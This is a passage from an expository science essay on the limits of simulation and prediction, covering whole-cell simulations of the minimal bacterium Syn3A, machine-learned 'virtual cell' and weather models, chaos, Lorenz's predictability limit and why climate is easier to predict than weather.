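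Hassabis also cites Veo 3, Google's video generator, which was trained on videos and produces realistic footage of flowing liquids. This is weaker evidence than AlphaFold because a viewer can't tell whether a plausible-looking splash is the one a particular glass of water would have made.

The case against the conjecture is clearest when the pattern to be learned is the exact course of events. A neural network failed to predict the complicated parts of a cellular automaton, and chaos prevents anyone from predicting a single molecular trajectory for long. Hassabis acknowledged in the interview that chaotic systems could be hard to model. In 2026, he and Manyika put the idea more cautiously, suggesting that "maybe in the limit" a classical system could simulate or learn most natural systems.

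## A whole bacterial cell

Molecular dynamics can simulate small amounts of the proteins, membranes and water that make up most of a bacterium. But a whole bacterium contains billions of atoms, takes at least several minutes to grow and divide, and depends on chemical reactions that most force fields leave out. In 2026, a group at the University of Illinois simulated the complete life cycle of one of the simplest living bacteria by using a model that did not represent individual atoms.

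### The minimal cell

The bacterium is called JCVI-syn3A, or Syn3A, after the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, which developed it. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes how researchers chemically synthesised the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* and transplanted it into living *Mycoplasma* cells. They then removed genes the cell could do without, which roughly halved the genome. Syn3A has 493 genes on one circular chromosome of 543,000 base pairs, the paired units of DNA.

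The minimal cell's genome and size are about a tenth of those of *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, according to *Generating Chromosome Geometries in a Minimal Cell From Cryo-Electron Tomograms*. A newborn cell is a sphere about 400 nanometres across, with a single membrane and no nucleus. Biologists have counted its proteins and photographed its interior with electron microscopes. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala told Quanta Magazine that earlier attempts to model entire cells fell short because most cells are too complex. She said modellers need to know "what Lego bricks go into" a cell.

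### Four methods in one simulation

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) combined several methods in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* because no single method suits every process in a cell. *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, from the newsletter Plenty of Room, lists the processes each method handles.

Differential equations describe metabolism, such as the breakdown of sugar and the production of lipids for the membrane. They give the rate at which the amount of each substance changes, given the current amounts. This works well for plentiful molecules because random fluctuations are small relative to their numbers, typically only 0.3% for a molecule with about 100,000 copies in the cell.

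If a cell contains about four copies of a molecule, that number typically fluctuates by two, or half the total, so an average is a poor guide. The model therefore treats the copying of genes into messenger RNA (mRNA) as a series of random events. Each possible reaction has a probability per second, and the computer draws random numbers to decide which one happens next and when. This part of the model ignores where the molecules are in the cell.

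Location matters when ribosomes translate mRNA into protein and when enzymes break the mRNA down. To simulate these processes, the model divides the cell into a lattice of cubes ten nanometres wide. RNA and protein molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes and can react only with molecules in the same cube. A newborn cell contains about 33,500 cubes, each large enough for roughly 100,000 atoms.

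The model represents the chromosome as a flexible chain of about 54,000 beads, one for every ten base pairs. The beads move under the forces between them and random kicks that stand in for the surrounding water. SMC protein complexes pull the DNA into loops, and topoisomerase enzymes let its strands pass through one another.

The methods exchange results as the simulation runs. Metabolism supplies the building blocks for new DNA, so a shortage slows the copying of the chromosome. The chromosome's position determines where each gene is on the lattice. New lipids and membrane proteins enlarge the cell.

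The group simulated 50 cells on the supercomputer Delta. Each simulation took four to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), and together they used 15,000 GPU hours, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). One of the two GPUs computed only the chromosome's motion. A real Syn3A cell completes its cycle in 105 minutes, 55 to 80 times faster than the simulation.

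### Which results are predictions

On average, the length of the simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real one, according to Zane Thornburg in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. An earlier model, which treated the whole cell as evenly mixed, gave a cycle of 97 minutes.

The length of the cycle depends mainly on how fast the membrane grows. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey‐Schulten, 2026) reports that in this simulation the cell takes 65 minutes to double its volume and 105 minutes to double its surface area. A sphere with twice the volume has only 1.59 times the surface area, so the cell needs 26% more membrane than that before it can become two spheres of the original size.

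The agreement on the length of the cell cycle is impressive, but it was not a blind prediction. The group used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cells grew, knew from measurements that the cell divides symmetrically, and repeatedly refined the model by comparing it with experiments. A harder test would be to predict how removing a gene or changing the nutrients would affect the growth rate before measuring it.

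The time to copy the DNA depends even more directly on an input. The group set the copying speed at 100 base pairs per second, based on measurements in another *Mycoplasma*. Two copying machines start at the same point and travel in opposite directions around the chromosome, so copying its 543,000 base pairs should take 543,000 ÷ 200 = 2,715 seconds, or 45 minutes. In the simulation, copying started at five minutes and ended by 50. The agreement mainly shows that the simulated metabolism supplied building blocks fast enough.

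DNA sequencing provides a check on these timings. While a cell is copying its chromosome, it has two copies of the starting point but only one of the end point, so a culture contains more starting points than end points. The measured ratio is about 1.2, and Maytin and colleagues give 1.28 for the simulation. They counted cells of all ages equally, but young cells are more common in a steadily growing culture. The standard formula that allows for this, 2 raised to the power 45/105, gives about 1.35, which is somewhat further from the measured ratio.

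The mRNA lifetimes are better evidence, because the group did not set them individually. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier version of the model, in which each molecule's lifetime resulted from its length and how it diffused through the cell. The 2026 model also reproduces measured lifetimes and the number of ribosomes.

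The simulation also predicts how much cells differ. At division, each molecule goes to one daughter or the other almost like a coin toss, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. If the parent has 100 copies of a protein, a daughter typically gets between 45 and 55. If it has four copies, there is a one-in-eight chance that one daughter gets none.

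### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't represent atoms, so it can't calculate from physics how fast an enzyme works or whether two proteins bind, and researchers have to supply every reaction and its rate. The model also leaves out polysomes, groups of ribosomes that read the same mRNA at the same time, so it makes too little of some large proteins. Maytin and colleagues estimate that 20–40% of Syn3A's ribosomes could belong to polysomes.

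The largest invented element in the simulation is a force of about 12 piconewtons that pushes the two daughter chromosomes apart. This force is roughly twice the pull of a single motor protein, and nothing in the real cell is known to produce it. Many bacteria have special machinery for separating their chromosomes, but Syn3A lacks it.

In a follow-up study of the chromosome alone, Maytin and colleagues tested whether SMC complexes could separate the chromosomes without the extra force. They varied the number of complexes (*N*), their speed along the DNA (*v*, in base pairs per second) and how long each one stays attached (*τ*, in seconds). The outcome depended mostly on *Nvτ* divided by the length of the chromosome, which is roughly the fraction of the DNA pulled into loops. Chromosomes generally separated when this ratio was above 1. Two of the 27 combinations were exceptions. One with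 a ratio of 0.92 (*N* = 20, *v* = 500, *τ* = 50) succeeded, and one with a ratio of 1.29 (*N* = 35, *v* = 200, *τ* = 100) failed.

Because computing power was limited, this version simulated only microseconds of the chromosome's random motion for every two seconds of the cell's life. The DNA became too compact, so the group also had to spread it out artificially, by temporarily tripling the width of the beads. They acknowledge that this may make up for a missing force, such as the electrical repulsion between strands. Even with the wider beads, the DNA pushed the ribosomes towards the edge of the cell within minutes, whereas microscope images show them spread almost evenly.

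Some earlier models had evenly spread ribosomes, but only because researchers held them in place where experiments had found them, as *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* explains.

### Molecular dynamics of an entire cell

Another group has tried to build a model of Syn3A from its molecules. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) represents the molecules as beads, each standing for up to four non-hydrogen atoms and the hydrogens attached to them. This makes molecular dynamics about a thousand times faster. The model cell contains 60,887 soluble proteins, 503 ribosomes, 1.3 million lipids and 1.7 million small molecules. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins. With the water inside and around the cell, the model has 561 million beads, which represent more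 than six billion atoms.

Despite the paper's title, the model did not run. The standard software had trouble with so many particles, especially with a molecule as large as the chromosome. Stevens and colleagues expected to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future. One hundred microseconds is one 63-millionth of the cell cycle. The simulated cell also could not feed, grow or divide, however long the simulation ran, because the method does not include chemical reactions.

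Three years later, Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues built a smaller model of Syn3A and simulated it for a nanosecond (*Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, 2026). The model has half the diameter of a typical cell, and so about an eighth of the volume. Their software packed the molecules into it in four minutes on an ordinary workstation. They built two other large models in the same way.

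| Model | Particles | Atoms represented | Time simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn3A (Stevens and colleagues) | 561 million beads | over 6 billion | none |
| Syn3A at half the diameter (Westendorp and colleagues) | 87 million beads | about 1 billion | 1 nanosecond |
| Mitochondrion, a compartment of larger cells (Westendorp and colleagues) | 985 million beads | over 10 billion | 1 nanosecond |
| Coronavirus in a droplet (Westendorp and colleagues) | 1 billion atoms | 1 billion | none |

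The nanosecond runs were meant to check that the models were stable, so longer runs are probably possible. The droplet is the only model in the table with individual atoms. The group could adjust the atoms' starting positions but could not simulate their motion, because calculating the electrical forces between distant atoms took too much memory. The limit was in their software and hardware, since other researchers had already run a similar droplet on a supercomputer.

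### One cell cycle, atom by atom

An all-atom simulation of one 105-minute cell cycle (6,300 seconds) would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps of two femtoseconds each. Each step would have to update six billion atoms, which makes about 2 × 10²⁸ updates in total. The special-purpose machine Anton 3 performs about 5.8 × 10¹¹ updates per second, so it would take about a billion years to simulate the cycle.

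Storing the state would be easy by comparison. Six numbers for each of six billion atoms, at eight bytes per number, take up about 290 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large server. Calculating the forces takes more memory, but supercomputers have simulated more atoms than this for short times.

More processors would reduce the billion years only up to a point, because the steps must run one after another. Even if a larger machine could simulate the entire cell at the 580,000 steps per second that Anton 3 reaches with a million atoms, the cycle would still take about 170,000 years. At the top speed of Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, it would take 87,000 years.

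To finish in one year, a computer would have to complete a step every ten picoseconds. Light travels three millimetres in that time, so parts of the machine further apart than this could not exchange information during a step, even though electrical forces act between atoms across the cell. A faster answer would therefore need longer steps or a shortcut, and nobody knows whether a shortcut exists for the full motion of the atoms.

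The result would not be exact either, because a living cell constantly makes and breaks bonds, which a standard force field does not allow. Some learned force models do allow it, but they are slower. At 0.7 microseconds per atom per step, the fastest speed quoted for the Tauri models in the previous section, a million GPUs would need about 420 million years to simulate the cycle, even if they lost no time exchanging data. The Illinois model took less than a week on two GPUs, roughly 10¹⁶ times less computing, but it cannot derive the reactions from physics.

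### Unknown rates and an unknown starting state

Modellers need to know how fast each reaction in the cell goes, and faster computers would not provide that information. According to the 2022 paper on the earlier model, no bacterium has had all its reaction rates measured, so the model uses some values from other organisms. Those values may be inaccurate, because an enzyme in one species may work several times faster than its counterpart in another.

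Researchers can run simulations with many possible rates and keep those that match the experiments, but different combinations may match equally well. In the study of SMC complexes, for example, the separation of the chromosomes depends mostly on *N* × *v* × *τ*, so twice as many complexes that each stay half as long would give nearly the same result. Researchers therefore can't determine all three numbers by watching chromosomes separate and have to measure them in other ways.

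Some of the reactions are unknown. When Stevens and colleagues built their model, 91 of Syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes still had no known function. The 2026 simulation used placeholders for some such genes, according to *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life*, a news summary reposted by Dr CLÉiRIGh (2026).

Such genes can be necessary for a cell's normal shape. Syn3A's predecessor, JCVI-syn3.0, had even fewer genes and grew into cells of irregular shapes and sizes. In 2021, James Pelletier and colleagues found that seven of the genes restored in Syn3A were needed together to bring back a normal shape. Two were known to take part in cell division. Another codes for an enzyme whose target nobody knew, and the other four code for membrane proteins of unknown function. A modeller working from known functions would have had little reason to include those five.

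An exact simulation would not require knowing what each gene does, because the genome's sequence is known and a protein's behaviour would follow from its atoms and the forces between them. But the simulation would have to start from a complete cell, and a genome does not specify one. When researchers at the Venter Institute made the first cell with a synthetic genome, they had to transplant that genome into a living bacterium, which already had a membrane, ribosomes and thousands of working proteins.

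Nobody can measure the position of every molecule in a living cell. The best electron microscope images show frozen cells, and even those images have gaps. *A step toward testing drugs on virtual cells* (In Touch with Science, 2026) describes how one team rebuilt the membranes of a human cell from such images. Where parts of a membrane were missing or hard to make out, the team's software estimated the shape from the physics of how membranes bend. Stevens and colleagues did not know where in the cell 66 of Syn3A's 452 proteins belong.

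Researchers can start a simulation of a single protein in water from almost any arrangement and run it until the atoms settle into equilibrium. They can't do this with a cell, because a cell in equilibrium is dead. Also, 100 microseconds is too short for molecules to mix throughout the cell, so Stevens and colleagues expected their results to keep depending on how they first placed the molecules.

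How much the exact starting state matters depends on the question. The 50 simulated cells began with slightly different contents, yet on average they divided at about the right time. Real cells must also tolerate such differences, since each inherits a random share of its parent's molecules. A plausible starting state may be good enough to predict when a typical cell will divide, whereas a wrong reaction rate could shift the predicted time for every cell. Predicting which daughter will inherit the only copy of a rare protein would require far more exact knowledge of the starting state.

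### Human cells and learned models

A typical human cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms, some 17,000 times as many as the Syn3A model, and often takes about a day to divide. At Anton 3's rate, an all-atom simulation of one cell cycle would take about 240 trillion years. A model like the Illinois one would also be much harder to build, because a human cell has around 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the same genome produces cells as different as neurons and liver cells.

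Some researchers therefore try to predict a cell's behaviour without simulating it, much as AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape. They train neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells, and call the trained networks virtual cells. A common test is to predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when researchers switch one gene on or off. A model that did this reliably could help researchers choose which experiments to run.

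In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. One test used human cells in which the activity of two genes had been raised at once. The simple method multiplied the effects of raising each gene alone, so if one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and the other quadruples it, the method predicts an eightfold increase for the pair. It can't predict any interaction between the two genes, yet all the deep-learning models had larger errors. In predicting the effects of altering genes that had not been altered in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear formula, or even a prediction that every change has the same average effect.

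Researchers at the company Shift Bioscience argued later that year that the deep-learning models had done badly partly because of how they were scored. Most alterations strongly affect only a few genes, so a method that always predicts the average can score well while missing everything specific to the altered gene. They found that deep-learning models did beat such methods on scores designed to penalise this. The objection weakens the comparison with the average, but it applies less to the test with pairs of genes, where the simple method used the measured effect of altering each gene.

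The training data may be a more serious limitation. Most of the proteins that AlphaFold learned from have one main shape, but a cell's response depends on its type, its past exposures and its stage in the cell cycle. The usual way of measuring the activity of all its genes also destroys the cell, so researchers have to compare changed cells with different, unchanged ones. The model then has to separate the effect of the change from existing differences between the cells.

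The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has held a yearly competition for these models since 2025. It announced the latest winners in November 2026, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*. A winning model has done better than the other entries, but to be useful in drug research, it would also have to beat the simple methods on kinds of cells absent from its training data.

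## The atmosphere and the growth of small errors

The weather depends far more on its exact starting state than the timing of a bacterium's division does. Two atmospheres that are almost identical today will have completely different storms within a few weeks, even if the same laws govern both.

### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the problem in 1961, while running a simplified weather model with 12 variables. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed only three decimal places, so a value the computer had stored as 0.506127 became 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other.

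If two copies of a deterministic system start a small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time *t* is about

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Differences between the two copies grow if λ is positive, which makes the system chaotic, and shrink if it is negative. The formula holds only while the difference is small, because growth stops once the copies differ as much as two states picked at random.

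The same formula gives the length of a useful forecast. Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(*T*) equal to Δ, dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Lorenz's rounding error was about one part in 4,000. An error that doubles every four days doubles twelve times in 48 days and grows by a factor of 4,096, which fits what he saw.

Suppose errors in the weather double every two days, so that λ = ln 2 ÷ 2, or 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows the temperature to within 0.1 °C and can tolerate an error of 5 °C can forecast 11.3 days ahead. Measuring ten times more accurately adds ln 10 ÷ 0.35, or about 6.6 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. A forecast for 100 days ahead would need temperatures accurate to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ °C. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns on better measurement.

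In 1963 Lorenz published a much smaller chaotic system, a simplified description of a layer of fluid heated from below:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

Here *x* is the speed at which the fluid turns over, and *y* and *z* describe how the temperature varies across the layer. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.91, so a small error doubles roughly every 0.77 units of time.

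### Chaos without irreducibility, and the reverse

The fish rule from the first section, 4*r*(1 − *r*), has a shortcut even though it is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2 per week. But using the shortcut for week 1,000 requires knowing the starting angle θ to about 300 decimal digits. Those digits would have to come from a better measurement rather than a faster computer.

A computer running Rule 30, which has no known shortcut, is the reverse case. The voltages in its circuits always fluctuate slightly, but a logic gate treats any voltage near the high level as a 1 and outputs a clean high or low voltage. Small errors therefore shrink at every step instead of growing, so the machine is not chaotic in its voltages. Measuring them more precisely would not help anyone predict row 1,000,000, which requires more computing.

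The atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody has proved that it is also irreducible. The success of fast neural networks at forecasting suggests that parts of its behaviour are reducible.

### Why small eddies may set a fixed limit

According to the formula for *T*, a forecaster with good enough instruments could predict the weather a year ahead. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because air moves in eddies of very different sizes and the small ones change faster. A cumulus cloud can form and vanish within an hour, while a large low-pressure system lasts for days. A small error in the smallest eddies soon makes the forecast of them completely wrong. The error then spreads to eddies about twice their size, and from those to still larger ones.

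Suppose an error takes 12 hours to spread from eddies 200 kilometres wide to eddies 400 kilometres wide. In the kind of turbulence that aircraft have measured at these scales, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power two thirds. Each halving of the size therefore multiplies the time by 0.63. The step from 100 to 200 kilometres takes 7.6 hours, the step from 50 to 100 takes 4.8, and so on. Even infinitely many steps have a finite total:

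12 + 7.6 + 4.8 + 3.0 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 32 hours

The table compares this with a fluid in which every step takes the same 12 hours.

| The error starts in eddies of this size | Time to reach 400 km if every doubling takes 12 hours | Time to reach 400 km if smaller eddies are faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 24 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 km | 64 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 km | 104 hours | 32 hours |
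| 1 m | 223 hours | 32 hours |

In the first fluid, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by another 40 hours, as in ordinary chaos. In the second, measuring every gust down to a metre instead of a kilometre extends it by less than an hour. Most of the total time is taken up by the error spreading from 400 kilometres to the whole planet, which doesn't depend on how good the instruments were. Lorenz estimated that forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

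Researchers often call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the exponential growth of errors in Lorenz's three equations, which have no small eddies. The limit is not strictly absolute, because viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, and errors below that size grow exponentially, as they do in Lorenz's equations. But the smallest eddies turn over in about a tenth of a second, so measuring them ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about a second.

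The limit also depends on how energy is shared among the eddies, which Lorenz's 1969 model greatly simplified. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites recent work by Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues, who argue that the model illustrates the effect well but cannot reliably estimate the limit in days. The model leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms outside the tropics. Lorenz later accepted the criticism.

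### Estimates of the limit

The predictability horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than a random pick from past weather for the same place and date. The usual estimate of about two weeks predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in one of the first models of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks.

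More recent estimates mostly come from twin experiments, in which researchers run a model twice from almost identical starting states, treat one run as the truth and the other as a forecast, and record when the two become unrelated. In models with a grid fine enough to form thunderstorms, the errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days, a gain of up to five days. A five-day gain is close to what the formula for simple chaos predicts if errors double every day and a half.

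Twin experiments assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere, and they measure the limit for a single forecast of a given day's weather. Forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead by running a model many times from slightly different starts and averaging the results, which cancels some of the random errors. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found that these averages had skill up to about 23 days ahead, though averaging blurs individual storms.

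### How neural networks forecast the weather

A conventional weather model solves equations for air, heat and moisture on a grid, one time step at a time. A neural network instead learns from past weather records how to make each step. As *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes, researchers usually use about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations and a conventional model. They train the network to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its state at one time, then feed the output back in to forecast further ahead.

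These networks now beat the best conventional models on many common measures. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that the networks do better for forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. A standard measure of skill compares the predicted departures from normal for the time of year with the actual ones. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for one with no skill, and forecasters usually regard 0.6 as the threshold for usefulness. A network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days when forecasting the pressure pattern about five kilometres up.

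Such accuracy would have surprised Lorenz, who tried to forecast by finding a past day that resembled the present one and assuming that the same weather would follow. A later estimate found that a good match over the whole globe would require 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks can work with 40 years of records because they learn how local patterns develop instead of looking for a matching day. They can apply what they learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

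However, the networks do not reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. Tobias Selz and George Craig found this in 2023 by slightly changing a network's starting state. In a conventional model, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and shrinking them further hardly delays the outcome. In the network, disturbances of every size grew exponentially at the same moderate rate. The network is therefore chaotic like Lorenz's three equations, but it lacks the stronger effect he described in 1969.

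Chen and colleagues tested four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should. There is less evidence about rapid early growth. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with the maximum possible spread between forecasts, so the spread could not grow. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the expected spread and did not catch up. All the forecasts began on 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America.

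Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing growth to the training data. They used another of Lorenz's systems, with eight slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small eddies. Because its equations are known, they could choose how much of the system's behavior to include in the training data. They trained 12 networks of the same design. The network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced something like the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on only the slow variables at wider intervals. The coarser network's Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small.

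A network can forecast a system better even though it gets the system's Lyapunov exponent wrong. The exponent describes the fast growth of tiny errors in the small eddies, which stops once the forecast of those eddies is completely wrong. Errors in the large patterns then grow more slowly. A network that doesn't represent the small eddies can learn their average effect without tracking them, so it doesn't add errors at the scale where they grow fastest. This is called coarse-graining, and here it makes the forecast more accurate as well as needing less computation.

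The group found the same trade-off in a real weather network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small errors did not grow quickly in it. In the one-hour version, they grew more as they do in a conventional model, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Part of this drop may occur because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and each run adds its own error. It also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it shows the real butterfly effect.

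Researchers have also trained neural networks to run the weather backwards. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction in reverse makes small disturbances grow rapidly. A network still recovered past weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days back. This is possible only because the network's data largely omit the small scales, where friction has most of its effect.

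Conventional models still forecast record-breaking extremes better than the networks do, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the scales missing from the networks may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues found that three of their four models did not move energy from small scales to large ones as the real atmosphere does, even though the models' forecasts were skilful.

### Skill past 30 days

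Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by testing whether GraphCast, a neural-network weather model from Google DeepMind, could have forecast much further ahead from a better starting state. Because a neural network is differentiable, a computer can work backwards from a forecast's error to calculate how to change each number in the starting state to reduce that error. The researchers adjusted the starting state until the error fell over the first two days of a forecast, then lengthened the period by three days and repeated the process.

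They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, with forecasts of 14 days. At ten days, the error was on average 86% lower than with the original start, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the dates, they extended the period to 32 days and used numbers with more digits. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in estimating it.

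But these were forecasts of weather that had already happened. The procedure needs the actual weather of the following weeks to find the starting conditions that lead to it, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such conditions in advance.

We can also find a start of this kind for a sequence that nobody could have predicted, such as a series of coin tosses. Suppose we double a number between 0 and 1 repeatedly, dropping the whole-number part each time, and write heads whenever the number is at least one half and tails otherwise. Starting from 0.6875, the numbers are 0.6875, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5, which gives heads, tails, heads, heads. For any series of tosses, however long, the starting number whose binary digits match the tosses (1 for heads, 0 for tails) reproduces it exactly.

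The weather fit is more demanding than this, because GraphCast's starting state has about 11 million adjustable numbers and the 32 days of weather it had to match contain about 64 times as many. But neighbouring points have similar weather, so far fewer of the numbers to match are independent. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which is physically plausible because ERA5 is known to underestimate it. Adding only this average adjustment to each starting state reduced the error by 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

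Some of those changes corrected faults in GraphCast rather than in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The improvement in Pangu-Weather still suggests that better starting states would help real forecasts. But a small difference in GraphCast doubles about once a day, so it grows about a billionfold in 30 days. A starting state must therefore be extremely precise to lead to the right weather after a month, and the fits with fewer digits stopped improving at around 14 days.

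Vonich and Hakim go further and conclude that errors in small eddies may affect large patterns only weakly. If so, a network without fast error growth would be closer to the truth than a conventional model. The 2026 work by Hassanzadeh and colleagues weakens this argument. In their test system, errors in the small variables certainly spread to the large ones, yet networks trained on coarse data still showed no fast growth. GraphCast's behaviour is therefore not evidence that fast error growth is absent from the atmosphere. Its grid spacing in these experiments was about 100 kilometres, too coarse to include the thunderstorms in which errors grow fastest.

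### Gas molecules and black holes

At scales below the smallest eddies, air consists of molecules that each collide billions of times per second. Each collision magnifies an error in a molecule's path by a factor of roughly 200, which is the distance between collisions divided by the width of a molecule. After ten collisions, the error has grown by a factor of about 10²³.

At that rate, even extremely small influences matter. In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel considered moving a gram of matter by a centimetre on the star Sirius. The resulting change in gravity is enough to make the paths of gas molecules on Earth unpredictable within a fraction of a second. The physicist Michael Berry later considered a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. Its pull would shift one molecule relative to its neighbour by about 10⁻¹⁴⁵ metres between collisions. That shift would grow by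 a factor of about 10¹³⁵, to the width of a molecule, in fewer than 60 collisions, or about ten nanoseconds in ordinary air.

An exact simulation of the molecules in a room would have to include everything in the universe that exerts a force on them, because omitting any of these forces would change how the molecules collide. The changed collisions don't affect temperature and pressure, because these are averages over enormous numbers of molecules. But if Lorenz's 1969 argument is right, the changed collisions do slightly alter the smallest eddies, and that difference grows to the scale of the weather about as fast as any other small error.

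Three bodies interacting only through gravity can be similarly sensitive to small errors. In 2020 Tjarda Boekholt, Simon Portegies Zwart and Mauri Valtonen simulated three black holes that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each simulation forwards and then backwards to check whether the black holes returned to where they had started. The black holes did not return when the calculation used too few digits. The researchers added digits until the runs became reversible, which let them measure how much each system magnifies small errors.

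Researchers concluded that up to 5% of the black hole triples they studied would need starting positions more precise than the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, at which physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to fail. A light year is about 6 × 10⁵⁰ Planck lengths. No possible measurement would be precise enough for these triples. The calculation used Newton's gravity, which leaves out the energy that real black holes lose through gravitational waves when they pass close to each other.

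### Why the climate is easier to predict

Forecasters can predict that Chicago will be warmer in July ten years from now than in the January before it, but not whether it will rain there on a given day that July. Climate is the statistics of weather, which depend mostly on conditions such as sunlight and the composition of the air rather than on where each storm started.

In Lorenz's three equations, the long-term effect of a change is also predictable even though the state at any particular time is not. Two runs from different starting points soon have different values of *z* at any given moment, but over a long time both average about 23.5. Raising the 28 in the second equation to 29, which corresponds to stronger heating, raises the average of *z* by about one.

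A short calculation gives a rough estimate of Earth's average temperature. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and the planet reflects about 30% of it. The rest is spread over a sphere with four times the area of the disc that intercepts it, which leaves 238 watts per square metre. A surface that radiates this much heat has a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The actual average at the ground is about 15 °C because greenhouse gases trap heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps nearly four more watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by about 1 °C if nothing else changed.

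Other things do change, especially water vapour, ice and clouds, and together they probably raise the warming to between 2.5 and 4 °C. Uncertainty about clouds accounts for most of the width of this range, and chaos for little of it. Clouds are too small for most global models to represent directly, so modellers use approximate formulas instead. A model can therefore reproduce the weather's sensitivity to small errors and still get the climate wrong.

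A system's long-term statistics can also be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways this can happen. In one, the system is multistable, which means it has several long-term patterns of behaviour and its starting state determines which one it follows. With 24.5 in place of 28 in Lorenz's equations, some starting states lead to permanent chaos and others to a steady flow. Similarly, an ice-covered Earth would reflect so much sunlight that it could stay frozen under the same Sun that would keep an ice-free Earth warm. Near a boundary between two such patterns, a small error in the starting state can change even the long-term averages.

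In the other case, which Heninger and Johnson call non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. Past records then become a poor guide to the future, and a model fitted to them may reproduce a pattern that no longer exists. Some regularities may still survive, such as how energy is distributed among eddies of different sizes.

Neural networks trained on past weather face a related difficulty with climate change, because the atmosphere is moving into conditions that are not in the records. Some networks trained on coarse climate simulations reproduce the main statistics of those simulations. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified tests in which models with missing variables failed to respond correctly when outside conditions changed. A good ten-day forecast does not show that a network will respond correctly to climate change.

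### The Navier–Stokes equations can blow up

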